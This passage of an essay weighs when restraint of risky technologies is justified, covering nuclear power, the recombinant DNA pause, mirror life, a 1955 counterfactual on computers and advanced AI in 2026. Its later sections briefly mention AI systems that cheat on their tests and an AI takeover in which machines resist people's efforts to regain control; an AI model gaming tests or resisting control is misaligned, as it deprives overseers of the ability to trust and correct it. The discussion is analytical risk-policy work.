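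Price applies this to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. He argues that anyone who dismisses a danger that large must be extremely sure of being right, and that the editors could not have been, because leading scientists disagreed. He takes a rough upper limit on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

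The aviation figure is per flight, and Price does not say what the equivalent unit is for AI. If the unit is a year, a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone still means 800 expected deaths a year. The limit is much stricter if it covers the whole future of the technology. Price calls the figure very crude, and it is more useful for showing how far current estimates are from ordinary safety standards than as a legal limit.

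Price also considers the objection that his principle would prohibit almost everything if someone imagined a big enough disaster. He grants that the worry is reasonable and answers that people have to rely on experts to say which dangers are credible. He adds that the objection hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This is a fair answer to Pascal's mugger, but it doesn't show that those probabilities are correct.

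A low bar can also cause a dispute about how bad the harm is. Carter and Peterson point out that an environmental agency may regard the loss of a species as a disaster while a builder does not. In 2012 a rare spider delayed a $15 million highway project in Texas for several weeks. Steglich-Petersen replies that people settle such conflicts of interest through politics, whichever rule they use. The builder and the agency would presumably agree that human extinction is a disaster.

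Judged by expected loss, a much smaller chance of disaster can justify studying a technology than stopping it. Suppose a disaster would kill eight billion people, and the government again values each life at $10 million, for a total of $80 quadrillion. A study that costs $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a way to remove the danger is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 800 million. Stopping the technology would certainly remove the danger but cost $1 trillion, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 1 in 80,000. A government that believes the chance is one in a million should therefore pay for the study and let the technology continue.

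A danger can therefore deserve study without being likely enough to justify stopping, so an argument that stopping would be excessive doesn't show that the study would waste money. The two thresholds are closer together if stopping costs little, or if waiting for the study means losing the chance to stop later. The low threshold for studies needs a limit too, because 1,000 studies of imaginary disasters would cost $10 billion. Hansson's tests can rule out most of these disasters cheaply before anyone pays for a full study.

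The table applies each rule to three chances that a technology will kill everyone, with the same invented costs. The de minimis rule uses a threshold of one in a million.

| Rule | One in ten | One in a thousand | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Stop: 800 million expected deaths | Stop: 8 million expected deaths | Neither stop nor pay for the study: 8 expected deaths |
| De minimis threshold | Count the risk | Count the risk | Ignore the risk |
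| Weak precautionary principle | Don't wait for proof before taking cost-effective measures | Don't wait for proof before taking cost-effective measures | Few measures would be cost-effective |
| Strong precautionary principle, whatever the cost | Stop until developers prove safety | Stop until developers prove safety | Stop until developers prove safety, unless a threshold excludes the risk |
| Gardiner's conditions | Avoid the worst case if the figure is unreliable and people care little about the gains | Avoid the worst case if the figure is unreliable and people care little about the gains | Probably not realistic enough to count |
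| Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle | Stop, unless safeguards work as well for less | Stop, unless safeguards work as well for less | Take only very cheap precautions |
| Price's low bar | Take the danger seriously | Take the danger seriously | Below his rough limit of one in 10 million |

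## Choosing how much restraint the evidence justifies

Possible measures range from studying a technology to stopping it. In between, a government can monitor the technology's use, set conditions on that use, decide beforehand which findings would make it step in, or halt the work temporarily. The table lists six measures, from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | What it costs | How easily people can reverse it |
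|---|---|---|---|
| Study | A stated mechanism that nobody has refuted | Researchers' time and money | Completely |
| Monitoring | A mechanism, and something measurable that would show it at work | Staff, paperwork and some privacy | Easily |
| Safety conditions | Some evidence that the harm can happen and that the condition would reduce it | Higher prices and slower work | Fairly easily, although firms design their plants around the rules |
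| Limits triggered by stated findings | Agreement on which finding would show that the danger is close | Little before the finding, and as much as a pause or ban after it | Easily before the finding; afterwards it depends on the rule for lifting the limit |
| Temporary pause | A serious danger that could arrive before the studies are finished | The benefits lost in the meantime | Easily at first, with more difficulty once teams have broken up |
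| Ban | Strong evidence of a very large harm, or very little to lose | All the benefits, for as long as the ban lasts | Quickly on paper, slowly in practice, because skills and funding have gone |

The more severe measures need stronger evidence mainly because they require greater sacrifices. If a ban requires almost no sacrifice, weaker evidence is enough, as with the visitor who should put down a pistol even though it is probably not loaded. A government therefore doesn't have to try every milder measure before using a more severe one.

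The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) includes most of this range. It covers federally funded experiments that could make a virus, microbe or other biological agent more dangerous. Scientists must continually monitor whether their work is moving in that direction. If an experiment might make an agent spread more easily, evade the immune system or have one of five other listed effects, an independent board reviews it, and the scientists must follow a plan for limiting the risk. If the work unexpectedly meets the policy's definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report this can lose federal funding for up to five years. The government will not fund an experiment known from the start to meet the definition.

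A limit of this kind works only if scientists can tell when they have reached it. The American definition depends partly on whether the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", and people can disagree about that for almost any work on disease. According to a Chinese report on Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy might prove both too loose and too strict. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that the agencies define objective criteria. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the prohibition itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society expects the prohibition to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, and would rather the money went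 to safer laboratories and training.

### Paying to keep a choice open

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Cass Sunstein, who proposed the precautionary rule for catastrophes, also used option value to support an *irreversible harm principle*. Under this principle, regulators should be willing to pay something to stay flexible when a loss would be permanent and they don't know how likely it is or when it might come. An investor does much the same when he pays for the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later.

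Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new chemical would bring benefits worth $10 billion. There is a 10 percent chance that it would permanently poison the groundwater, at a cost of $50 billion. A study would settle the question in a year, and the delay would reduce the benefits to $9 billion. The government has three choices:

- A ban is worth nothing, since it brings neither benefit nor harm.
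- Immediate approval is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $5 billion on average.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = $8.1 billion, because the government approves the chemical only if the study finds it safe.

Waiting is worth $3.1 billion more than approving the chemical at once, but officials who compared only approval and a ban would have chosen approval.

Now suppose the damage is reversible. If the chemical is harmful, people notice within the year and withdraw it after it has done $1 billion of damage. Immediate approval is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = $8.9 billion, more than the $8.1 billion from waiting. People learn from using the chemical what they would have learned from the study, and they get the benefits a year earlier.

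The result also depends on how good the study is. In the first example, where the damage is permanent, suppose the study never raises a false alarm but might miss a real danger. Waiting then beats immediate approval only if the study has at least a one in four chance of detecting the danger. If nobody does the study, officials face the same choice a year later, when approval is worth only $4 billion.

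Restraint can be irreversible too. A government may be unable to reopen a power station it has closed, and patients may die waiting for a medicine that regulators later approve. Sunstein accepts that going ahead and holding back can both cause irreversible losses, so his principle doesn't automatically favour delay.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The calculation above assumes that the government can still say no after a year. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why this often isn't true. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and change has become slow and expensive. People now call this the *Collingridge dilemma*.

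The car was one of his examples. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust from untarred roads. The commission could easily have shaped the car's future, but it had no way to foresee what cars would do to cities. Later governments could see the traffic and the polluted air, but by then millions of people lived where they needed a car.

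Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct, so that mistakes matter less. Another partial solution is to agree early, when few people have money at stake, on a finding that would trigger a limit, and to apply the limit only if the evidence arrives. But people have to guess the right warning sign in advance. The royal commission, for example, would probably have chosen a limit on dust.

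The dilemma makes early restraint more attractive, but it also means early restraint will often target the wrong harm. It is therefore a stronger argument for modest early measures than for bans.

### Thierer's case against precaution

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, thinks that even modest precaution usually does more harm than people realise. Writing in 2017 on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he argued that if people base policy on worst-case scenarios, "best-case scenarios will never come about". He considers a lost benefit as real as an injury but harder to see, because the people whom a missing invention would have saved don't know who they are. A regulator will face the victims of a dangerous product it approves, but will probably never hear a complaint about a lifesaving product it blocks.

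Thierer's example is the driverless car. *The Automatic Motorist*, a silent film from 1911, shows a robot chauffeur that malfunctions and carries a newly married couple into outer space. Since then, though, human drivers have killed millions of people. Thierer notes that about 40,000 people died on American roads in the year before he wrote, and that human error accounted for 94 percent of accidents. If driverless cars could prevent only a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 4,000 more deaths. The 94 percent figure doesn't show how many deaths they would prevent, because a computer may make mistakes that a person would not. But regulators can't ignore the lives driverless cars might save just because the number is uncertain, since the danger they fear is uncertain too.

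He adds that people have repeatedly adapted to new technology by trial and error, and that imaginary dangers distract from serious ones. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to deny others the benefits of experiment. His claim that the alarmists are "almost always wrong" goes further than the record of past warnings supports, but the rest of his case doesn't depend on it, because a lost benefit matters even when the warning was reasonable.

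### What slowing nuclear power cost

Nuclear power is a good test of Thierer's argument because researchers have estimated deaths from both nuclear power and fossil fuels. Coal and other fossil fuels kill people in ordinary use by polluting the air, while reactors kill people mainly in serious accidents. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. By the same reasoning, people died because utilities burned coal when they could have run reactors.

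Germany offers the clearest evidence, because it closed working reactors soon after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, they attributed about 1,100 extra deaths a year to the added air pollution. In the version later published in a journal, they put the total cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, most of it from those deaths. They concluded that the closures were worthwhile only if one greatly overestimated the danger of an accident.

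For comparison, United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. At 1,100 deaths a year, the German closures would match that toll in less than four years. Estimates that include everyone in Europe who received a small dose run to tens of thousands, so the comparison depends on which estimate is used.

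This supports Thierer well, but fear doesn't explain every reactor that went unbuilt. American utilities cancelled orders for more than 100 reactors, many of them because construction was running far over budget, interest rates were high, and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. Some of the safety rules that raised costs may also have prevented accidents, though we can't know how many.

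The German result also depends on what replaced the reactors. If wind turbines had immediately replaced all of their output, the closures would have caused few deaths from air pollution. Anyone who proposes to hold a technology back should therefore ask what people will use in its place and how dangerous that is.

Thierer's reliance on trial and error suits nuclear power because even its worst accidents leave people alive to learn from them. After Chernobyl, engineers changed the design of similar reactors, and other countries kept theirs running. The argument is much weaker against a danger that could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Lost benefits still count, but we can't weigh them by assuming that people will fix their mistakes later.

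### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s held back research that later proved very useful, and lost little by doing so. Hansson praised their caution because it was temporary.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried the virus's genes into people, and Berg put off the experiment. No one had evidence that such bacteria would cause cancer. But each step that could lead to cancer was plausible, and scientists could test it.

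In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for resisting antibiotics or making toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. The letter had no legal force, but laboratories seem to have complied. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause applied only to specific experiments and would be reviewed within months.

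About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), they agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines, which influenced those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists could do the safest experiments in ordinary laboratories. Riskier ones required sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the scientists agreed not to do a few of the most dangerous experiments.

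The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, and scientists then tested the original fear. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

James Watson, one of the letter's signers, later called the episode an overreaction. The feared epidemic never came, so a list of false alarms could reasonably include it. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and bacteria with an added human gene were producing insulin by 1978. Even if the pause delayed this by the full seven months, diabetics still had insulin from pigs and cattle. The strict rules that followed slowed research for longer and probably did more harm.

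This pause was also unusually easy because only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and no company was yet selling a product. The organisers kept to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and most ethical questions, which made agreement easier but drew criticism afterwards.

### Mirror life

A more recent call for restraint concerns organisms that nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. According to the Congressional Research Service, some scientists think making one is more than ten years away and would be very expensive.

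In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create such a bacterium. A 299-page technical report set out their reasons. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror germ. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria also depend on molecular shape. Many nutrients have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. If it escaped, it might spread through soil, water and living hosts, and no one could remove it.

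Some of the people who warned about mirror life had wanted to build it themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among them, and mentions a $3 million American grant from 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". These researchers had nothing obvious to gain from changing their minds, though the change doesn't prove that their new view is right.

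The researchers wrote in *Science* that they "cannot rule out" an invasion by mirror bacteria that would kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Taken alone, that is a mere possibility argument. The technical report strengthens it by giving steps that biologists can check against what they know of immunity and ecology. The warning also does well on Hansson's symmetry tests, because nobody has described an equally plausible way for a mirror bacterium to save as many lives as it might destroy, and the danger can't arise unless somebody builds one.

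The researchers said nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that these would pose no extraordinary danger, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. They asked funders not to support such projects, but wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue. These molecules can't reproduce, and drugs made from them could last longer because the body breaks them down slowly.

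### Objections and decisions in 2025 and 2026

Much of the disagreement since then has been about how good the evidence is. Asimov Press points out that the words "may" and "possible" occur hundreds of times in the technical report, and that nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or how deadly it would be. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which one participant said significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another said natural barriers might stop anyone from creating a mirror organism. According to the Russian-language site KZ24, British government advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

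These are good reasons to doubt any precise estimate, but weaker reasons to build a mirror bacterium, because nobody has found much use for one. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says mirror life offers "no practical benefit". Thierer's objection about lost benefits is therefore weak here, provided the limit covers only organisms.

Deciding where the limit should begin is harder. The ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for drugs. It would also bring scientists closer to a mirror cell. Some scientists consider making a mirror ribosome a line that nobody should cross, according to the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). At the American workshop, one speaker said it might be such a line because scientists might get a mixture of proteins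 and ribosomes to copy itself and then enclose it in a membrane. Another replied that large technical hurdles may still remain between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror cell.

The threshold for a ban depends on whether it covers only mirror cells or mirror ribosomes too. The previous section valued the loss of everyone alive at $80 quadrillion. If mirror cells would bring benefits worth $1 billion, banning them is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 80 million. If mirror ribosomes would bring $100 billion in new drugs, extending the ban to them must lower the chance by more than a further 1 in 800,000, so someone can reasonably support the first ban and oppose the second.

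At the workshop, James Smith proposed a middle course in which scientists would agree on clear technical milestones and stop at each one to review the evidence before going further. Smith works for the fund that the group that issued the warning set up to continue the discussion. Others wanted more precise terms first. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025) records that experts at a British meeting in January 2025 had already asked for a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can reproduce, so that regulation would not stifle useful work.

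Funders have acted sooner than legislators. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity that funds scientific research, said it would not support efforts to create mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board stated in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. In July, a footnote in the American policy on dangerous research ruled out federal money for creating mirror organisms. The policy doesn't prohibit privately funded work, and it generally allows research done only on computers. Huxiu reports that no government has yet banned mirror life by law, and that scientists still disagree about whether to do so now.

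Scientists identified a specific danger from mirror life before anyone had built it, the opposite of the royal commission's experience with cars. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues that a lead time of at least ten years lets governments develop safeguards alongside the science instead of imposing them afterwards. BBC Science Focus reports that the UN board found laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes, so that lead time may shrink.

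### Signs of badly chosen restraint

Restraint is likely to outlast its reasons if nobody has decided what would end it. In 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to suspend research that might make germs more dangerous. Huxiu counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Under the 2026 policy, these projects stay suspended until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the new review process. This administrative condition doesn't depend on what anyone learns about the projects' risks. The 1974 letter set a better condition because it tied the pause to a meeting where scientists would assess the danger.

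An end condition is of little use unless someone is gathering the evidence needed to meet it. In the example of the chemical, waiting without a study reduced the value of approval from $5 billion to $4 billion and taught officials nothing. Gathering evidence is particularly difficult for mirror life, because the most direct way to show that a mirror bacterium is harmless would be to make one. Participants at the American workshop suggested testing mirror components in animals or in small lab-grown models of organs, and one called for a research agenda to narrow the gap between the experts' estimates. If nobody funds this work, the call for restraint will become a permanent ban by default. Society would lose little by never making mirror cells, but it could lose a great deal if the ban also ruled out mirror ribosomes.

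Restraint may also achieve little if rivals carry on, a problem that also applies to companies that pause AI development. Suppose that three laboratories in different countries each have a 2 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, for a total chance of about 5.9 percent. If one stops, the total falls to about 4 percent. But if the other two hire its staff, speed up and raise their chances to 3 percent each, the total returns to about 5.9 percent, and the country that stopped has lost the benefits without making anyone safer.

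Restraint can still be useful when a rival exists, but whoever proposes it should find out what the rivals would do. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that the United States should work with other scientific powers, especially China, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It also advises against secrecy, since the materials and skills are available around the world. An agreement has better prospects now than it would if a race had already begun. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who gave the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, so an agreement made soon would not require any country to abandon a project.

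## Would restraint have been right in the 1950s?

An American official deciding in 1955 whether to hold computers back would have had little to read on the subject. He could have found brief warnings from Turing and Wiener, Newman's doubts about whether programmers could predict what their own programs would do, and many magazine articles about robots. Wiener did not publish his full argument about misdirected goals until 1960, and Samuel replied later that year. But the official could have found out fairly precisely what the machines of 1955 could do.

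### The computers of 1955

In December of that year, Weik (1955) described 84 types of American machine for the US Army in *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*. He wrote that people had stopped asking what a computer could do and now asked how they could use one in their business. The field was moving so fast, he added, that some machines were obsolete while engineers were still installing them. Clemson University's *College and University Computers in the Southeast US, 1955-1961* puts the number of computers in use nationwide at 240. That count seems to leave out simple electronic calculators, since IBM alone had more than 2,400 of one model in operation.

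The IBM 704 was one of the large new machines. According to Weik's survey, IBM had built one and had orders for 35 more. The first customer was Livermore, the California laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. A basic system rented for $30,550 a month. It could do about 4,400 multiplications a second, and its main memory held 8,192 numbers. That is about 37 kilobytes, far less than one photograph on a modern phone. In 1950 Turing had guessed that a program would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the imitation game, roughly 3,400 times the 295,000 or so that the 704's main memory held.

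Most customers wanted something cheaper. IBM had 120 of its smaller 650 model in use and 750 on order, at $3,250 a month. Companies used computers for payrolls and insurance premiums, and American Airlines used one to track unsold seats. The armed forces had paid for much of the early development because they needed firing tables for guns and calculations for nuclear weapons, and could not wait for businesses to create a market.

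The most ambitious military project was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network that would combine reports from many radar stations and help officers direct the defence against Soviet bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed it, begins its history of the project in September 1949, when an American aircraft returned to Alaska with radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. A prototype of the SAGE computer was running in 1955, according to Computer History Wiki's *AN/FSQ-7*. According to History of Information, the finished machine had 49,000 valves, ran about 75,000 instructions a second and used up to three megawatts of power.

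SAGE also shows how much money was at stake, although nobody in 1955 knew what it would finally cost. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) puts the cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars, while the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* gives a figure of more than $10 billion.

### What the evidence supported

Turing's warning applied only once machines could think, and none could in 1955. The robots in magazines added very little reason to worry, since people raise similar alarms about harmless technologies. The mechanism was still sound in outline, because a fast machine that learns may do unforeseen damage before anyone steps in. But nobody had explained how to make a machine capable enough to threaten a country, or how it would keep control once people tried to take it back.

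Computers in the 1950s had almost no chance of taking control. To do so, a computer would have needed broad knowledge of the world, a way to act on it, and a way to stop people from switching it off. People had to load the 704's punched cards and tapes. IBM expected a 650 to need three mathematicians and two operators for a single eight-hour shift. When a valve failed, someone had to replace it. SAGE was the most worrying case, because officers would rely on it to decide where to send armed aircraft. A mistake in its program could have killed people, or perhaps even helped start a war. But that would have been an accident rather than a takeover, and officers could make it less likely by checking the computer's reports before acting.

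The official still should not have put the chance of a takeover at zero, because the experts might have misjudged the machines. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that they had badly underestimated what computers could do by 1965, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a takeover by then if they had. Both numbers are invented and probably too high. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 1 in 10 million. This ignores the chance of a takeover if the experts were right, which was negligible.

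A government that did nothing in 1955 could also still act later. Only a few companies made large computers, public money paid for much of the work, and customers waited about 18 months for an IBM 704, so officials would have had some notice of where the machines were going. But a general ban soon became harder. By 1961 the country had 7,550 computers, according to Clemson University, more than 30 times as many as in 1955, and a ban would have disrupted thousands of offices. A narrower limit, such as keeping computers from launching weapons, would still have been much easier because it would not have disrupted office work such as payroll.

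Weik's remarks about obsolescence were a good reason to repeat the assessment every few years, because any reassurance based on the size of a computer's memory would soon be out of date.

### Three policies

The official could have tried to stop people from building computers, let them build computers freely, or let them build computers and paid researchers to study how to control machines that learn.

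Under a ban, the United States would have lost its air-defence network and everything that businesses and scientists were beginning to do with computers. Britain and the Soviet Union would also have had to stop. The Americans and the Soviets had been in a nuclear arms race since the Soviet test of 1949, so no American official would have counted on the Soviets stopping.

This comparison uses invented figures. Computers bring benefits worth $20 billion over the ten years to 1965. A takeover is assumed to kill all of the nearly 3 billion people then alive, and valuing each life at $1 million makes the loss about $3 quadrillion. If the chance of a takeover is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $300 million. The study costs $10 million, enough to pay 50 people $20,000 a year for ten years.

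| Policy | Benefits by 1965 | Cost of study | Expected loss from a takeover by 1965 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop building computers | None | None | None, if every country stops | 0 |
| Build them freely | $20 billion | None | $300 million | $19.7 billion |
| Build them and study control | $20 billion | $10 million | $300 million | $19.69 billion, plus whatever the study is worth later |

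A ban would have been better than building freely only if the chance of a takeover by 1965 was above about 1 in 150,000, nearly 70 times the estimate. A ban could also have protected people after 1965, but only if it lasted, and a later government could have imposed one with better evidence. A temporary pause would have taught people very little, because researchers needed computers to find out how learning machines behave.

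The choice between the other two policies depends on whether the study would be worth $10 million. If misdirected computers were later going to cause accidents costing $5 billion, the study would pay for itself by preventing one five-hundredth of the damage, even if it did not prevent a takeover. The researchers could have asked programmers to predict what a learning program would do after a day's practice, and recorded how often they were wrong. They could have timed how long operators took to notice a bad instruction. Meanwhile, the armed forces could have kept the decision to launch weapons in human hands at little cost.

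On these figures, building computers while studying how to control them was slightly better than the other policies, provided the study was of some use.

### Whether 1955 was too early to study control

A sceptic can argue that the study would have been useless. Researchers would have worked with short, handwritten programs on valve machines, while the systems that now cheat on their tests learn from vast amounts of data by methods nobody had in 1955. Isaac Asimov had introduced his three laws of robotics in 1942, as Hong notes. The first forbade robots to injure human beings, but an engineer could not have applied this rule on a 704, which had no means of recognising one. Programmers and mathematicians were also scarce, and their time had other uses. Worse, an official body might have written rules against the wrong harm, much as the royal commission on cars worried about dust.

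This is a strong case against a large programme or early regulation, but a weaker one against a group of 50 people, because some of their questions did not depend on the hardware. For example, how quickly an operator notices a mistake depends more on the operator than on the machine. Wiener also made a lot of progress in 1960, when the best example he had to reason from was a checkers program.

Critics on the other side regret that people wasted decades they could have spent preparing. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people's understanding of their machines should develop as fast as the machines' performance. He recalled the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. If the boy had had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding it. Hiring more people later can't speed up some research, because each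 experiment depends on the results of the one before. Researchers who started in 1955 would also have had years to agree on tests and limits before companies had billions of dollars at stake.

That argument assumes that the research would have kept progressing and that the people who built later machines would have listened. Neither is certain. A group that started in 1955 might have run out of ideas by 1960 and closed. But the official did not need to foresee seventy years of progress to justify a small study. He could have funded it for a few years and renewed the funding only if the researchers were learning something.

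### Wiener's refusal

Individual scientists could also exercise restraint. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles for an aircraft company asked Wiener for a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee, a wartime government body. Wiener refused and published his refusal as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, in *The Atlantic Monthly* (Wiener, 1947). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* dates the refusal to 1946 and attributes the request to the Air Force, but the note printed with the letter attributes it to the company scientist.

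Wiener wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not necessarily innocent. In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would do nothing to protect Americans. He therefore would not help, and he did not expect to publish anything that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He did not favour secrecy in general, and thought science would eventually die if the military kept its wartime limits on what scientists could tell each other.

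He admitted that the refusal was a formality, because the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. He hoped to raise the moral question and let other scientists decide for themselves.

Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article for the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but hard to defend. Nobody can tell in advance which results will be useful to an army, so a scientist who wants to withhold dangerous information might have to withhold everything. Fenwick also asked why Wiener condemned missiles but not the aerial bombing of whole cities, and pointed out that scientists themselves had drawn the military's attention to nuclear fission.

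Fenwick's objection about unforeseeable uses is a good one against Wiener's promise about future publications. It is weaker against Wiener's refusal, because the man who wrote to him had said what the paper would be used for. Wiener's claim about missiles was too broad, though. A missile that shoots down a bomber protects the city below, and defence against bombers was the purpose of SAGE.

The letter was about weapons that people would use deliberately, so it does not show that Wiener wanted to hold back computers for fear of a takeover. Acting alone, he could make a moral argument public at little sacrifice to himself, but by his own account he could not keep the information from the company. Only the government, which owned the paper and paid for much of the research, could have withheld it.

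### Judging the decision by its outcome

Governments and companies in the 1950s came closest to the policy of building freely, and no takeover followed. That outcome is very weak evidence about whether they decided well. Suppose that in 1955 an alarmist put the chance of a takeover by 1965 at 1 percent, and an official put it at 1 in 10 million. Both would have expected a quiet decade. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should, after ten years without a takeover, raise the probability of the official's view only to about 50.3 percent.

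The decision not to ban computers was reasonable because people in 1955 could check that the machines were weak, that they depended on their operators, and that a government could step in later. A freak accident with a computer afterward would not have made the decision less reasonable. Likewise, officers who let an untested machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons would have decided badly even if it had never fired one.

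A good outcome also can't show that the reasons people gave for a decision were right. Imagine two officials who both opposed a ban. One pointed out that the largest computers had tiny memories and stopped when someone cut the power. The other said that a machine can produce only what its maker has put into it. Events went as both expected, but only the first official's reason gave him a way to know when to change his mind. He would have had to reconsider as memories grew and machines began to learn, while the second could have given the same reason about any machine.

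## The same tests applied to advanced AI in 2026

In 1955 an official could dismiss the danger of a takeover within ten years because computers were weak and depended on their operators, and the government would have time to act later. By December 2026 computers were no longer weak, and people disagreed about whether they still depended on their operators and whether the government still had time to act later.

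### What has changed since 1955

Turing's warning applied only once machines could outthink people. They still can't at everything, but they already do much of the programming for their successors. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its own systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. If this goes far enough, an AI system could design and build its successor without human help, which developers call *recursive self-improvement*. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but might come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

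The record of false alarms is still a reason for doubt. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about AI for many years, told Canadian parliamentarians that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but that the danger from nuclear weapons was real, according to remarks published by openparliament.ca. He thinks AI is different in kind because a machine that thinks as people do could automate the process of automation. Anyone can say the technology they fear is different in kind, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A better reason to treat this warning differently is that engineers saw parts of the predicted mechanism in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Nobody has seen the last part, in which machines keep control after people try to take it back.

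AI is a harder case than mirror life under Hansson's symmetry tests. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Extinction would outweigh those benefits, so the warning still stands, but restraint would mean giving up far more with AI than with mirror bacteria, which nobody needs. The harm also depends much more on AI in general than on any one company's AI, since a rival could cause the same disaster.

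The forecasts of 0.4 and 3 percent for human extinction caused by AI are weak, but they are the best-known numbers available. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cause a million deaths because new medicines came later. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. To do that, it would have to remove about 3 percent of the risk under the 0.4 percent estimate, or about 0.4 percent of the risk under the 3 percent estimate. Under either estimate, a year's delay would probably be worthwhile if researchers used it well. If the delay caused ten million deaths, it would have to remove about 31 percent of the risk under the lower estimate or 4 percent under the higher one, so the choice of estimate would matter a great deal.

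But a delay could also raise the chance of disaster by letting a more careless developer take the lead, in which case neither estimate would justify the delay. Much of the argument in 2026 is about what a delay would achieve, whereas the case against a ban in 1955 rested on how unlikely a takeover was.

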